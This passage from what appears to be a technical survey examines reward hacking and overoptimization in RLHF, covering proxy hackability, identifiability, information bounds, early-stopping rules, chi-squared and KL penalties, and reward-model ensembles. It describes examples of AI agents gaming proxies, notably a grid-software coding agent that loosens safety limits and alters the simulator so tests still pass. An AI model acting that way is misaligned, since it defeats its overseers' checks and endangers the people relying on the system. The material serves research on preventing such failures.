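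Everitt and colleagues describe a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot could guess that the shower reward is false and bake cakes instead. But its observations fit equally well with the cake reward being false and the shower reward being correct.

They don't find this result surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. They therefore assume that the designers have made certain states safe from corruption, and that at most a fixed number of the others are corrupt. For a language model, a safe state might be an output whose score someone has checked, so assuming safe states already provides some information about the true score. They show that even with these assumptions and an easy environment, agents that use Bayesian reasoning to account for corruption can still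 come close to the maximum regret.

### Proxies that never mislead

Developers wouldn't need a stopping point if they had a proxy that was safe to maximize. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when such a proxy exists. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable, for a given set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

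In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and cleaning each room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth twice as much.

Whether a proxy is hackable also depends on the true values, which the proxy doesn't contain. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, a proxy that rewards each room equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen, though those two rooms together are worth only 2.5.

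A robot that makes fixed choices has only eight policies, but a language model can adjust the probabilities of its outputs by any small amount, which makes unhackable proxies much rarer. Skalse and colleagues proved that only two kinds of unhackable pair exist when the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with every small adjustment of that policy's probabilities. Either both rewards rank all the policies in the same order, or one reward gives every policy the same value.

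The proof relies on the fact that expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. Unless two linear functions are essentially the same, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. The theorem still applies when only almost optimal or almost deterministic policies are kept, because both sets contain open sets.

The condition is so strict that the good-C world fails it even though its proxy and true values rank the three answers in the same order. A policy that gives C 87% of the time and B the other 13% has a proxy score of 0.6192 and a true score of 0.9045. Switching to a policy that always gives A raises the proxy score to 0.62 but lowers the true score to 0.9. The pair is therefore hackable, but training with a KL penalty never makes that switch, and the true score rises throughout training.

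Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, there is a useful unhackable proxy that doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. For example, it can score some policies equally even though their true rewards differ. Some infinite sets without an open subset also allow such proxies, though others don't. Ten saved checkpoints are a finite set, so some proxy would never put them in the wrong order. But the theorem doesn't imply that the developers' own proxy has this property, and checking would require the checkpoints' true scores.

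Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, because it counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, even a pair that training is very unlikely to reach. In their example, a proxy for dishwashing gives no credit for solving climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes won't stumble on a solution. They also limit their proofs to finite environments. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it gives no estimate of how often training will lower the true score.

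### What unlimited preference labels would settle

Human labels can often distinguish the two worlds. If labelers choose between A and C according to the formula used to train reward models, they prefer A about 62% of the time in the bad-C world and 49% in the good-C world. Developers could then identify the right world from around 150 comparisons, with roughly a 5% chance of error. But they would first need to know to compare A with C, and some differences would remain hidden no matter how many labels they collected.

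*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) analyzes what infinite data would reveal about the true reward. In the paper's terms, a reward is partially identifiable if several different reward functions fit the data perfectly. How precisely the data identifies the true reward depends on what the labelers compare and how they make mistakes.

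In the most favourable case, labelers compare all possible fragments of behaviour and, as the usual formula assumes, make more mistakes when two fragments are closer in value. Their error rates can then be used to work out how large the differences in value are, and infinite data determines the reward everywhere except on transitions that can't happen. If labelers compare only complete runs from an initial state, the data also doesn't determine how the reward is divided among the steps or what it is in states that no run can reach.

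Labelers who never make mistakes provide less information than those who sometimes do, because their choices reveal only which option is better, not by how much. Suppose A is worth 0.9, C is worth 0.4 and B is worth either 0.6 or 0.7. Perfect labelers always rank A above B and B above C, so their labels can't show which value B has. A 50–50 gamble between A and C is worth 0.65, which is better than B if B is worth 0.6 but worse if B is worth 0.7. The size of the gaps between options therefore matters whenever an action has an uncertain result.

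The ambiguity is often harmless if developers want only an optimal policy for the environment where they collected the data. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data they studied, including the usual noisy comparisons, are sufficient for this purpose. The main exception is comparisons without mistakes.

A change of environment is more dangerous because, if the new environment leads to very different states, the learned reward there depends mostly on how the learning algorithm generalizes. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a reward is learned from demonstrations, and actions have different chances of leading to each next state than they did in training, the learned reward for those actions can be essentially anything.

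Real datasets are finite, so they can also leave reachable outputs unlabelled. Stiennon's 65,000 comparisons, for example, cover at most about 130,000 summaries. If those summaries are independent samples from the base policy, a kind of output that the policy produces once in a million samples has about a 12% chance of appearing among them. If the proxy overrates that kind of output, optimization can then make it common. Even infinitely many labels would determine only what labelers prefer, which Wen and colleagues showed can differ from what is correct.

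### How much information a safe objective needs

If a proxy carried enough information about the true reward, developers could maximize it fully without having to find where the true score peaks. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved a lower bound on how much information that would take in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designers fix the proxy in advance, and it scores only outcomes, not how the agent reached them. True rewards lie between −1 and 1.

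They compare a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designers' wishes with a highly capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward function. The uninformed policy is fairly harmless, like a robot with a random neural network that falls over and lies there. The best such policy has an expected true reward of V₀. The capable agent is much more dangerous, because it may rearrange the world to suit a meaningless goal. The best arbitrary reward function leads to an expected true reward of V̄, which they take to be close to zero. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ and V₀.

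One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The agent's proxy score rises when there are fewer outages and when simulated safety tests pass. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent could reduce them by loosening the safety limits, and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that did nothing or acted at random would leave the grid roughly as it was.

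For full optimization to stay above the threshold on average, Marklund and colleagues proved that the proxy must satisfy

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the mutual information, in bits, between the true reward r\* and the proxy r̂. D(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that does so with probability b. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the best arbitrary reward function. Each outcome has an average probability, taken over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages.

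The divergence D is large when safe outcomes are rare and therefore take many bits to identify. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach the safe outcome the designers had in mind, so the proxy must also identify alternatives. In the simplest version of the proof, the outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, only one of which is attainable. The designers don't know which one, so the proxy needs to give its top score to a safe outcome in most of the groups. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the bits required for each group add up.

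With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. A preference label carries at most one bit, so Stiennon's 65,000 labels would provide less than 3% of that. But a reward model starts out as a language model trained on human writing, which contains a lot of information about what people want.

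A few hundred kilobytes is not prohibitive, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing one complete outcome for the coding agent could take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of alternatives. However, describing an outcome in full can take many more bits than identifying a safe one. Even if only one outcome in a billion billion is safe, about 60 bits are enough to identify one. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than that or p is extremely small, and nobody has measured either for a real system.

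The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, an outcome is a prompt together with a reply. The model can give any reply, so p is the probability of the most common prompt. If the rewards were independent, designers would need separate information for every prompt. Learning that people dislike flattery in an answer about cooking would not help predict whether they dislike it in an answer about medicine. Reward models are useful because they can generalize between such cases.

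Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by dividing outcomes into known groups whose members all have the same true reward, though rewards are still independent across groups. The same bound holds, with p measuring how easily an agent can reach a whole group. If an agent can nearly always reach some outcome in a group, 1/p is close to one and the requirement may be only a few bits.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping similar outcomes will help much in practice, because the outcomes in a group may all be attainable or all unattainable. In that case the group is no easier to reach than a single outcome. This is plausible for some physical outcomes but much less so for a chatbot. A chatbot can politely refuse a particular prompt only when that prompt arrives, but it can always give some polite refusal. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller account of generalization to future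 work.

### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues also proved that a weak proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't optimize it too hard, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However small the information budget, some proxy within it beats V₀ on average at some level of KL-penalized optimization. The proof assumes only that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, so the agent can gain by choosing among them.

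The proof builds a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding independent noise, so a smaller η makes the proxy less informative. At the base policy, the noise has no covariance with the true reward on average. By the covariance rule, the expected true reward therefore initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of optimization must increase the expected true reward.

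This shows that a suitable limit exists, but not where the peak is or how much optimization is too much. It also applies to a proxy that the proof constructs, and the developers' proxy may behave differently. The covariance at the base policy is about 0.0097 in the bad-C world, so light optimization helps, but about −0.0097 in the mirrored world, so even the lightest optimization does harm. Developers would need some information about the true score to know which world they were in. V₀ is also a low baseline, since it describes a policy with no information, whereas the base policy in RLHF has already learned a great deal from people.

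All these results concern a proxy fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating it while the agent acts, for example by asking the designers about outcomes the agent is uncertain about. The proxy would then need to contain less at the start, but training would again involve querying the true metric.

### Does knowing where labels are biased help?

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper with planned experiments but no results, tries to calculate how many queries developers need when the feedback is biased on some prompts. It assumes that a fraction α of prompts are hard, and that two possible worlds differ only in the true rewards on those prompts. Labels on the hard prompts come out one way with probability ½ + ε, while labels on the other prompts are coin flips. γ is the average true reward lost by using the best policy for the wrong world.

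Gaikwad proved that after n queries any learner's expected loss, in the worse of the two worlds, is at least

(γ/4) × exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε) ≈ 8ε² for small ε.

To reduce the loss to η, here a target loss, a learner therefore needs

n ≥ ln(γ/4η) / (ακ) ≈ ln(γ/4η) / (8αε²).

Gaikwad then gives the learner a calibration oracle, which identifies the hard prompts but doesn't reveal their true rewards. The learner asks for labels only on those prompts and follows the majority. According to Gaikwad, it then needs at most

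Q = ln(γ/η) / (2αε²)

queries. Both formulas grow in proportion to 1/(αε²), so they don't show that the oracle gives any advantage in the number of queries. With α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and a target loss of γ/100, the lower bound for any learner is about 794 queries, while the guarantee with the oracle is about 4,605. Gaikwad acknowledges that the two formulas match up to constants, but still concludes that the oracle overcomes the barrier.

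The same lower bound applies to a learner with an oracle that identifies the hard prompts, because the proof depends on how often those prompts arrive, which the oracle can't change. The oracle can reduce the number of labels needed. Q counts every prompt the learner draws, but the learner needs labels only for the hard ones, so about 230 labels would be enough in this example.

The definition of bias has a more basic problem. Gaikwad states that labels favour the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and on the hard prompts A is better in the first world and B is better in the second. In the second world, labels favour B with probability ½ − ε, so they favour A with probability ½ + ε, the same as in the first world.

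The labels then have the same distribution in both worlds, so no number of queries can distinguish the worlds, and any learner loses at least γ/2 in one of them. The oracle doesn't help, because it shows where the labels are unreliable but not which action is truly better. If the labels favoured different actions in the two worlds, the formulas would make sense, but enough ordinary labels would distinguish the worlds without the oracle. Gaikwad's planned simulation has two actions and reverses which one is better on hard prompts, so the problem affects the paper's own example.

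### Real proxy errors are not worst-case

The best objection to these impossibility results is that nobody trains against an arbitrary proxy. Reward models learn from human choices, and their mistakes follow patterns, such as favoring longer outputs. Gao and colleagues found regular curves, and Gui and colleagues rarely saw the true score fall when choosing among up to 32 outputs. Aouad and colleagues derived a formula for the peak gold score that fits their data with R² between 97% and 99%. It holds for proxies of several sizes, for labels with and without noise, and for two optimization methods. Such regularity would be unexpected if the errors were arbitrary.

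Wahi makes a related distinction between three quantities: the largest gap between proxy and true reward among all possible policies, the gap that occurs during training, and the largest fall in true reward during a run. Maximizing the proxy doesn't usually maximize the gap, so a result about the worst policy may reveal little about an ordinary run.

Whether an error does harm also depends on the base policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a poor output whose proxy score is below the best output's but above the current average. If the base policy produces the poor output more often than the best one, training can stall near the poor output, even though the proxy ranks the two correctly.

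In the three-answer example, suppose C's base probability is two in a million instead of 2%, with A and B sharing the rest. At 1/λ = 200, the policy still gives C only about 0.02% of the time, and the true score in the bad-C world is almost exactly 0.9, compared with 0.555 before. Developers can measure the base policy's probabilities without any true scores, so they can sometimes tell that a possible error is too rare to matter yet.

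This objection seems right about ordinary practice, but it assumes that errors in the new run will resemble errors someone has already measured. Aouad and colleagues used gold scores to establish their pattern. Their theory also makes the strong assumption that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a single normal distribution.

In the three-answer example, developers might estimate the odds that C is good from past experience. At even odds, the best stopping point moves only from 1/λ = 29 to about 34. If the probability that C is good exceeds 10/11, C's expected value is higher than A's, and developers should never stop. But those odds have to come from true scores on similar outputs, and they may be wrong for a new reward model or a new group of users. Developers couldn't detect this from the proxy scores, which would be the same either way. Without past true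 scores, they could instead assume a limit on the size of the proxy's error, though Everitt and colleagues point out that assuming a small limit at every state would fail in all of their opening examples.

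## How much optimization is safe if the proxy's error is bounded in advance?

Assuming that the proxy's error is small on every output is unrealistic. Developers can instead assume that the proxy and the true reward rank policies in broadly the same order, or that the two are correlated on the outputs the base policy usually produces. Both of these weaker assumptions allow large errors on some outputs. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that some amount of optimization is safe, whereas a numerical bound on the error lets developers calculate a safe amount.

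### Error as an angle

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the proxy's error as an angle. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t),

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. To get a policy's expected reward, multiply the reward for each state and action by its occupancy and add up the results. If each occupancy measure is a point in space, a reward function is therefore a direction, and a policy earns more the farther it lies in that direction. For a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, the occupancy measure is just the list of probabilities of the possible replies.

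The angle between the proxy and the true reward is zero when they rank all policies in the same order and 180° when they rank them in opposite orders. Before measuring the angle, the researchers remove any part of a reward that can't affect the ranking, such as a constant bonus for every reply. In the three-answer example, the angle is about 1° in the good-C world and exactly 90° in the bad-C world.

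The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly the steepest path through it. From a starting point inside the polytope, the path first runs straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises if the angle between the proxy's direction and its own is below 90°. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each turn also reduces the proxy gain per unit of distance, which makes a fall in true reward more likely as training continues.

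In the three-answer example, the steepest path moves probability from B to A and C until B has none left, at which point A has 69% and C has 31%. After that, training can raise the proxy score only by moving probability from A to C, which gains 11% as much per unit of distance as before. The true score rises throughout in the good-C world, but in the bad-C world it stays at 0.743 while B is losing probability and then falls to 0.4.

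### When to stop

Suppose developers know that the angle is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop before the first step for which

(proxy gain) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the proxy),

where the distance is between occupancy measures and the size is the length of the proxy's direction vector.

If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy, the proxy gain per unit of distance is cos φ times the proxy's size. The rule works because the true reward is at an angle of at most θ from the proxy, and therefore at most φ + θ from the step. The step can't lower the true reward as long as φ + θ is no more than 90°, which is equivalent to cos φ ≥ sin θ. Once φ + θ exceeds 90°, the step would lower some true reward within θ of the proxy, so developers can't continue without risking a loss.

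In the three-answer example, the rule stops training at the turn if θ is above 6.6°. Stopping there gives a true score of 0.916 in the good-C world, compared with 0.95 for full optimization, and avoids the fall in the bad-C world. If developers assume θ is 5°, the rule never stops training, and the true score in the bad-C world falls to 0.4.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. They picked a true reward and an unrelated reward at random and mixed them in different proportions to create proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 experiments without the rule, but never fell when the rule was used.

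Early stopping provided this safety but lost an average of about 10% of the true reward in the random worlds, 20% in the trees, 30% in ordinary grids and 44% in grids with a cliff to avoid. Losses varied widely between runs. The median loss in the random worlds was only about 0.1%, but some runs in every type of environment lost nearly everything. The researchers recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

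The rule could stop training too early to be useful if it has to protect against strange true rewards. For example, suppose a video game character earns points for moving right. At first, learning to move right also makes it more likely to fall into a pit than pressing buttons at random would. If the true reward might be for falling into pits, training has to stop before the character learns to jump. A small θ avoids this problem by ruling out true rewards so different from the proxy. The experiments also suggest that less reward is lost when θ is small.

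The objection is much stronger for language models. The angle gives every possible reply equal weight, including nonsense that the base policy would almost never write. If the reward model badly misjudges nonsense, the angle can be close to 90° even though the reward model is accurate on ordinary replies. The experiments also started from a uniformly random policy, which lies well inside the polytope. A language model already gives nearly every possible reply a probability close to zero, so its path would reach a face almost immediately, and with a θ near 90° the rule would stop optimization there. Developers would also have to estimate distances between occupancy measures, which Karwowski and colleagues say could take a lot of computation and be noisy.

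### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) avoids the problem of nonsense outputs by weighting each output by how often the base policy produces it. It defines a proxy as correlated with the true reward if their correlation ρ is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong about things the base policy almost never does. In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.88 in the bad-C world and almost exactly 1 in the good-C world. It is −0.88 in the mirror of the bad-C world, so assuming a positive correlation rules that world out.

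They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy until the policy's true reward is lower than the base policy's. Avoiding reward hacking in this sense is easier than avoiding overoptimization, because a policy can pass its peak true reward and lose most of its gains without falling below its starting point.

Their main theorem is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) × χ² ) ].

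Each gain is relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀, is another measure of how far the policy has moved, where μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the new and base policies, each scaled to sum to one.

To derive the bound, rescale the proxy P and the true reward T so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Then P − ρT has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under the base policy. Its average under the new policy is

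Σ (μ − μ₀)(P − ρT) = Σ [ √μ₀ (P − ρT) ] × [ (μ − μ₀)/√μ₀ ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. For the two brackets, these sums are 1 − ρ² and χ², so the average of P under the new policy exceeds ρ times the average of T by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

Best-of-n sampling shows how much the correlation matters. The ranking argument that gives its KL divergence also gives its chi-squared divergence, which is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table assumes a single prompt and normally distributed proxy scores.

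| n | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain, ρ = 0.8 | Guaranteed true gain, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.37 | −0.88 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −2.13 | −9.81 |

If the proxy and true reward have a correlation of 0.8, best-of-n can't do worse than the base policy for any n up to 21. At 0.4, the limit is 3. Beyond these limits, some true reward with the same correlation would fall below the base policy's level, but others can still rise. For example, if the proxy and true reward are jointly normal, the true gain is the correlation times the proxy gain, so it keeps rising with n. A developer who knows only the correlation can't rule out a true reward below the base policy's level.

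The guarantee weakens quickly in reinforcement learning because χ² grows at least exponentially with the KL divergence (χ² ≥ e^KL − 1). At a KL divergence of 10, √χ² is at least 148. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy gain would then have to exceed 89 standard deviations for the bound to be positive.

### Four realistic settings

The theorem suggests training a policy to maximize the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − ρ²) and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. λ is zero for a perfectly correlated proxy and close to σ for a weakly correlated one. The bound is zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximizes the objective exactly can't do worse than the base policy, though it might not do better. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases where the bound never rises above zero even though a policy could improve both rewards.

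The experiments used simulators for traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose, as well as RLHF. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, while the true reward depended on commuting time. Without a penalty, a computer-controlled car learned to stop on a ramp and block the cars behind it, which let highway traffic go faster. In the glucose simulator, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. For RLHF, an 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the true metric and a 70-million-parameter model as the proxy.

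The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state, which can miss the cumulative effect of small changes. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks similar to the base policy but can leave the patient with very different glucose levels. Comparing occupancy measures detects that difference. For a chatbot that gives one reply, the two comparisons are the same.

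The table gives median true rewards over five random seeds, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher (less negative) rewards are better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
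| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The χ² penalty on occupancy beat the base policy in all four settings. It compared only the states visited in the pandemic setting, but states and actions together in the traffic and glucose settings. Much of the improvement came from comparing occupancy measures, since a KL penalty on occupancy also did well and was slightly better than χ² for the pandemic.

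Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty strength. For each method, they trained policies at seven or more strengths, measured each policy's true reward, and reported the best. The results show that a good strength exists, but not that developers could have found it with the formula.

In the full results for the traffic simulator, the best strength for the χ² penalty on states and actions was 0.2σ, which the formula would recommend only for a correlation of about 0.98. At half that strength, results varied enormously between seeds. At a quarter, the median true reward was −54, almost as bad as with no penalty. A cautious developer who didn't know the correlation could use the full σ. This gave −1.85 in traffic, still better than the base policy, but −113 in the glucose simulator, which was worse than the base policy. An exact optimizer couldn't have done worse than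 the base policy at that strength, so the guarantee failed because training was only approximate. For example, the algorithm uses a second neural network to estimate how the occupancy measures differ.

In RLHF, a developer who had to guess the penalty's strength would have had much better odds of beating the base policy with χ² than with KL. The χ² penalty beat it at five of the nine strengths tested, and those five spanned a hundredfold range. The KL penalty did so at only two, about threefold apart. At its best strength, the KL penalty also failed badly with one of the five seeds. An AI judge preferred that policy's replies to the base policy's only 12% of the time, while the χ² policies all won between 52% and 54% of the time.

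### Why a KL penalty can fail

A KL penalty can fail badly when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy in KL divergence.

Suppose that, under the base policy, the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average proxy reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs gets the same increase at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the extreme rewards are errors, the true reward hardly changes, because almost all the outputs are the same as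 before. By contrast, if the proxy reward had a standard normal distribution, an increase of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.

The chi-squared (χ²) divergence penalizes this trick more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the two examples, χ² is about 100,000 and 100 million, so it grows as the policy relies on rarer outputs, while KL shrinks. This is because χ² depends on how many times more likely an output becomes, whereas KL depends only on the logarithm of that number.

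Current reward models may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that mostly looked normally distributed. They also searched for unusually high-scoring strings of text. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, yet it would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They didn't search every possible string, and they warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors. Developers can cap the reward, but this can cause new problems if the true reward has extreme values, as in stock trading.

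A KL penalty can fail even when the proxy's error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward is unbounded and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. But Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors aren't independent. In one of their examples, the true value and the errors are normally distributed, but the errors affect only outputs with true values between −1 and 1. The proxy is right on average at every true value, yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from these outputs, so selecting more strongly can't push the average true value above 1.

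The KL penalty also does poorly in the bad-C world, where no reward is extreme. Even at the ideal strength, the true score reaches only 0.862. With the correct correlation of 0.88, Laidlaw and colleagues' objective produces a policy that chooses A 95% of the time and C 5%. Its true score is 0.875, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.834. The same policy scores 0.902 in the good-C world, so caution lowers the score there by about 0.05.

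*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty, which puts a tighter limit on how much more likely an output can become. If rewards range from 0 to R and the penalty has strength λ, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can make an output up to about exp(R/λ) times more likely than it was before training. Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/λ. When R/λ is 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

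They build this penalty into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Their version changes one line of DPO and comes with a guarantee. Compared with any chosen policy, the trained policy's true reward falls short by at most an amount proportional to

√(C/n),

where n is the number of preference labels and C is 1 + χ² for the chosen policy. The labels come from outputs of the base policy, so C measures how well they cover the outputs that the chosen policy prefers. If a good policy is close to the base policy, a moderate number of labels is enough to match it, even if the labels say little about other policies. Standard DPO can need enough labels to cover every policy it might choose.

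This guarantee derives its limit on the error from the number of labels, so it doesn't need to assume a correlation. It does assume, among other things, that labelers choose according to the usual preference formula and that the set of possible policies contains the right one. The constant grows as e²ᴿ, which is already about 400 at R = 3.

To achieve the rate above, developers have to choose the penalty strength λ using C, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best value from the data. They also give a default that doesn't require true scores during training, only the number of labels and general properties of the model, such as the range of rewards. With this default, the shortfall is proportional to C/√n instead, so if C is 16, developers need 16 times as many labels for the same accuracy.

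### Where the bound could come from

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or directly from expert judgements. Overestimating θ makes a developer stop training too soon and lose some reward. If the developer underestimates θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the stopping rule does no better than unrestricted training.

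Correlation is easier to estimate, because developers can sample outputs from the base policy before training and have people rate them. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that if the reward model's mean squared error on such outputs is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. Preference labels can also give a rough estimate. If the proxy and true reward are jointly normal with correlation ρ and labelers make no mistakes, the proxy scores the better of two outputs higher with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 80% for ρ = 0.8 and 63% for ρ = 0.4. Developers then need information about the true reward only before training, and can compute the bound for later checkpoints without further ratings.

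The estimate can miss rare but serious errors. In the bad-C world, a sample of 100 outputs has a 13% chance of missing C. The developers would then see only A and B, calculate a correlation of exactly 1 and set the penalty to zero, and training would move all the probability to C. A small allowance for error in ρ helps, because the penalty is very sensitive to ρ when ρ is near 1. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.99 raises the recommended penalty from zero to 0.14σ. But a larger sample doesn't help if the ratings are wrong in the same way as the proxy, as with Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

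A reward model's accuracy on a public benchmark, where it has to pick the better of two responses, seems to be a poor substitute for this work. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relationship between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of different quality, and accuracy didn't fully capture overoptimization. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that scores on existing benchmarks correlate weakly with the performance of optimized policies.

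The three-answer example shows why accuracy can mislead. If pairs of different answers are drawn from the base policy, the proxy is right 92% of the time in the bad-C world, because C rarely appears, but full optimization still ends at C. Another proxy could make more mistakes and be much safer to optimize if those mistakes were spread randomly over good and bad answers, because the harm depends on whether optimization leads towards the mistakes, which accuracy doesn't measure.

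Kim and colleagues found three ways to make benchmarks more reliable. The better and worse responses should differ as little as possible except in correctness, each test should compare many good and bad responses, and the responses should come from a variety of models. These changes make it harder for a reward model to do well by relying on a feature such as length. But designing a benchmark only to predict overoptimization can go too far, because benchmark scores that correlated extremely well with the degree of overoptimization were worse at predicting performance on some practical tasks.

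## Do ensembles and pessimistic rewards work without the true metric?

Ensembles and pessimistic rewards can reduce overoptimization using only preference labels, but they catch only some kinds of error, and researchers have mostly tuned them with gold scores. Pessimistic methods lower the reward of outputs the reward model is uncertain about. They estimate the error separately for each output, using the labels or reward model developers already have. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee instead requires a single number for the proxy's overall error, which developers have to assume or measure.

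### Disagreement as a sign of error

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same labels with different random seeds. The seed determines some of a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. The models tend to give an output similar scores when the labels are enough to determine how good it is. Otherwise, each model's score depends partly on its seed, so a wide spread of scores is a sign that some of them are wrong.

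Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r₁, …, rₖ of k models into one reward:

- the mean, m = (r₁ + … + rₖ)/k;
- the worst case, min(r₁, …, rₖ);
- the variance-penalized mean, m − c × [(r₁ − m)² + … + (rₖ − m)²]/k, where c sets the price of disagreement.

Suppose three models score three answers to a question, and people would like only the first answer.

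| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Off-topic | 4.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.20 | −0.2 | −0.76 |
| Padded list | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

Model 1 overrates the off-topic answer so badly that the answer ranks above the good one on the mean. Both pessimistic rewards move it to last place, and any c above about 0.05 is enough. But all three models overrate the padded list by a similar amount, so it comes first under every rule, whatever the value of c.

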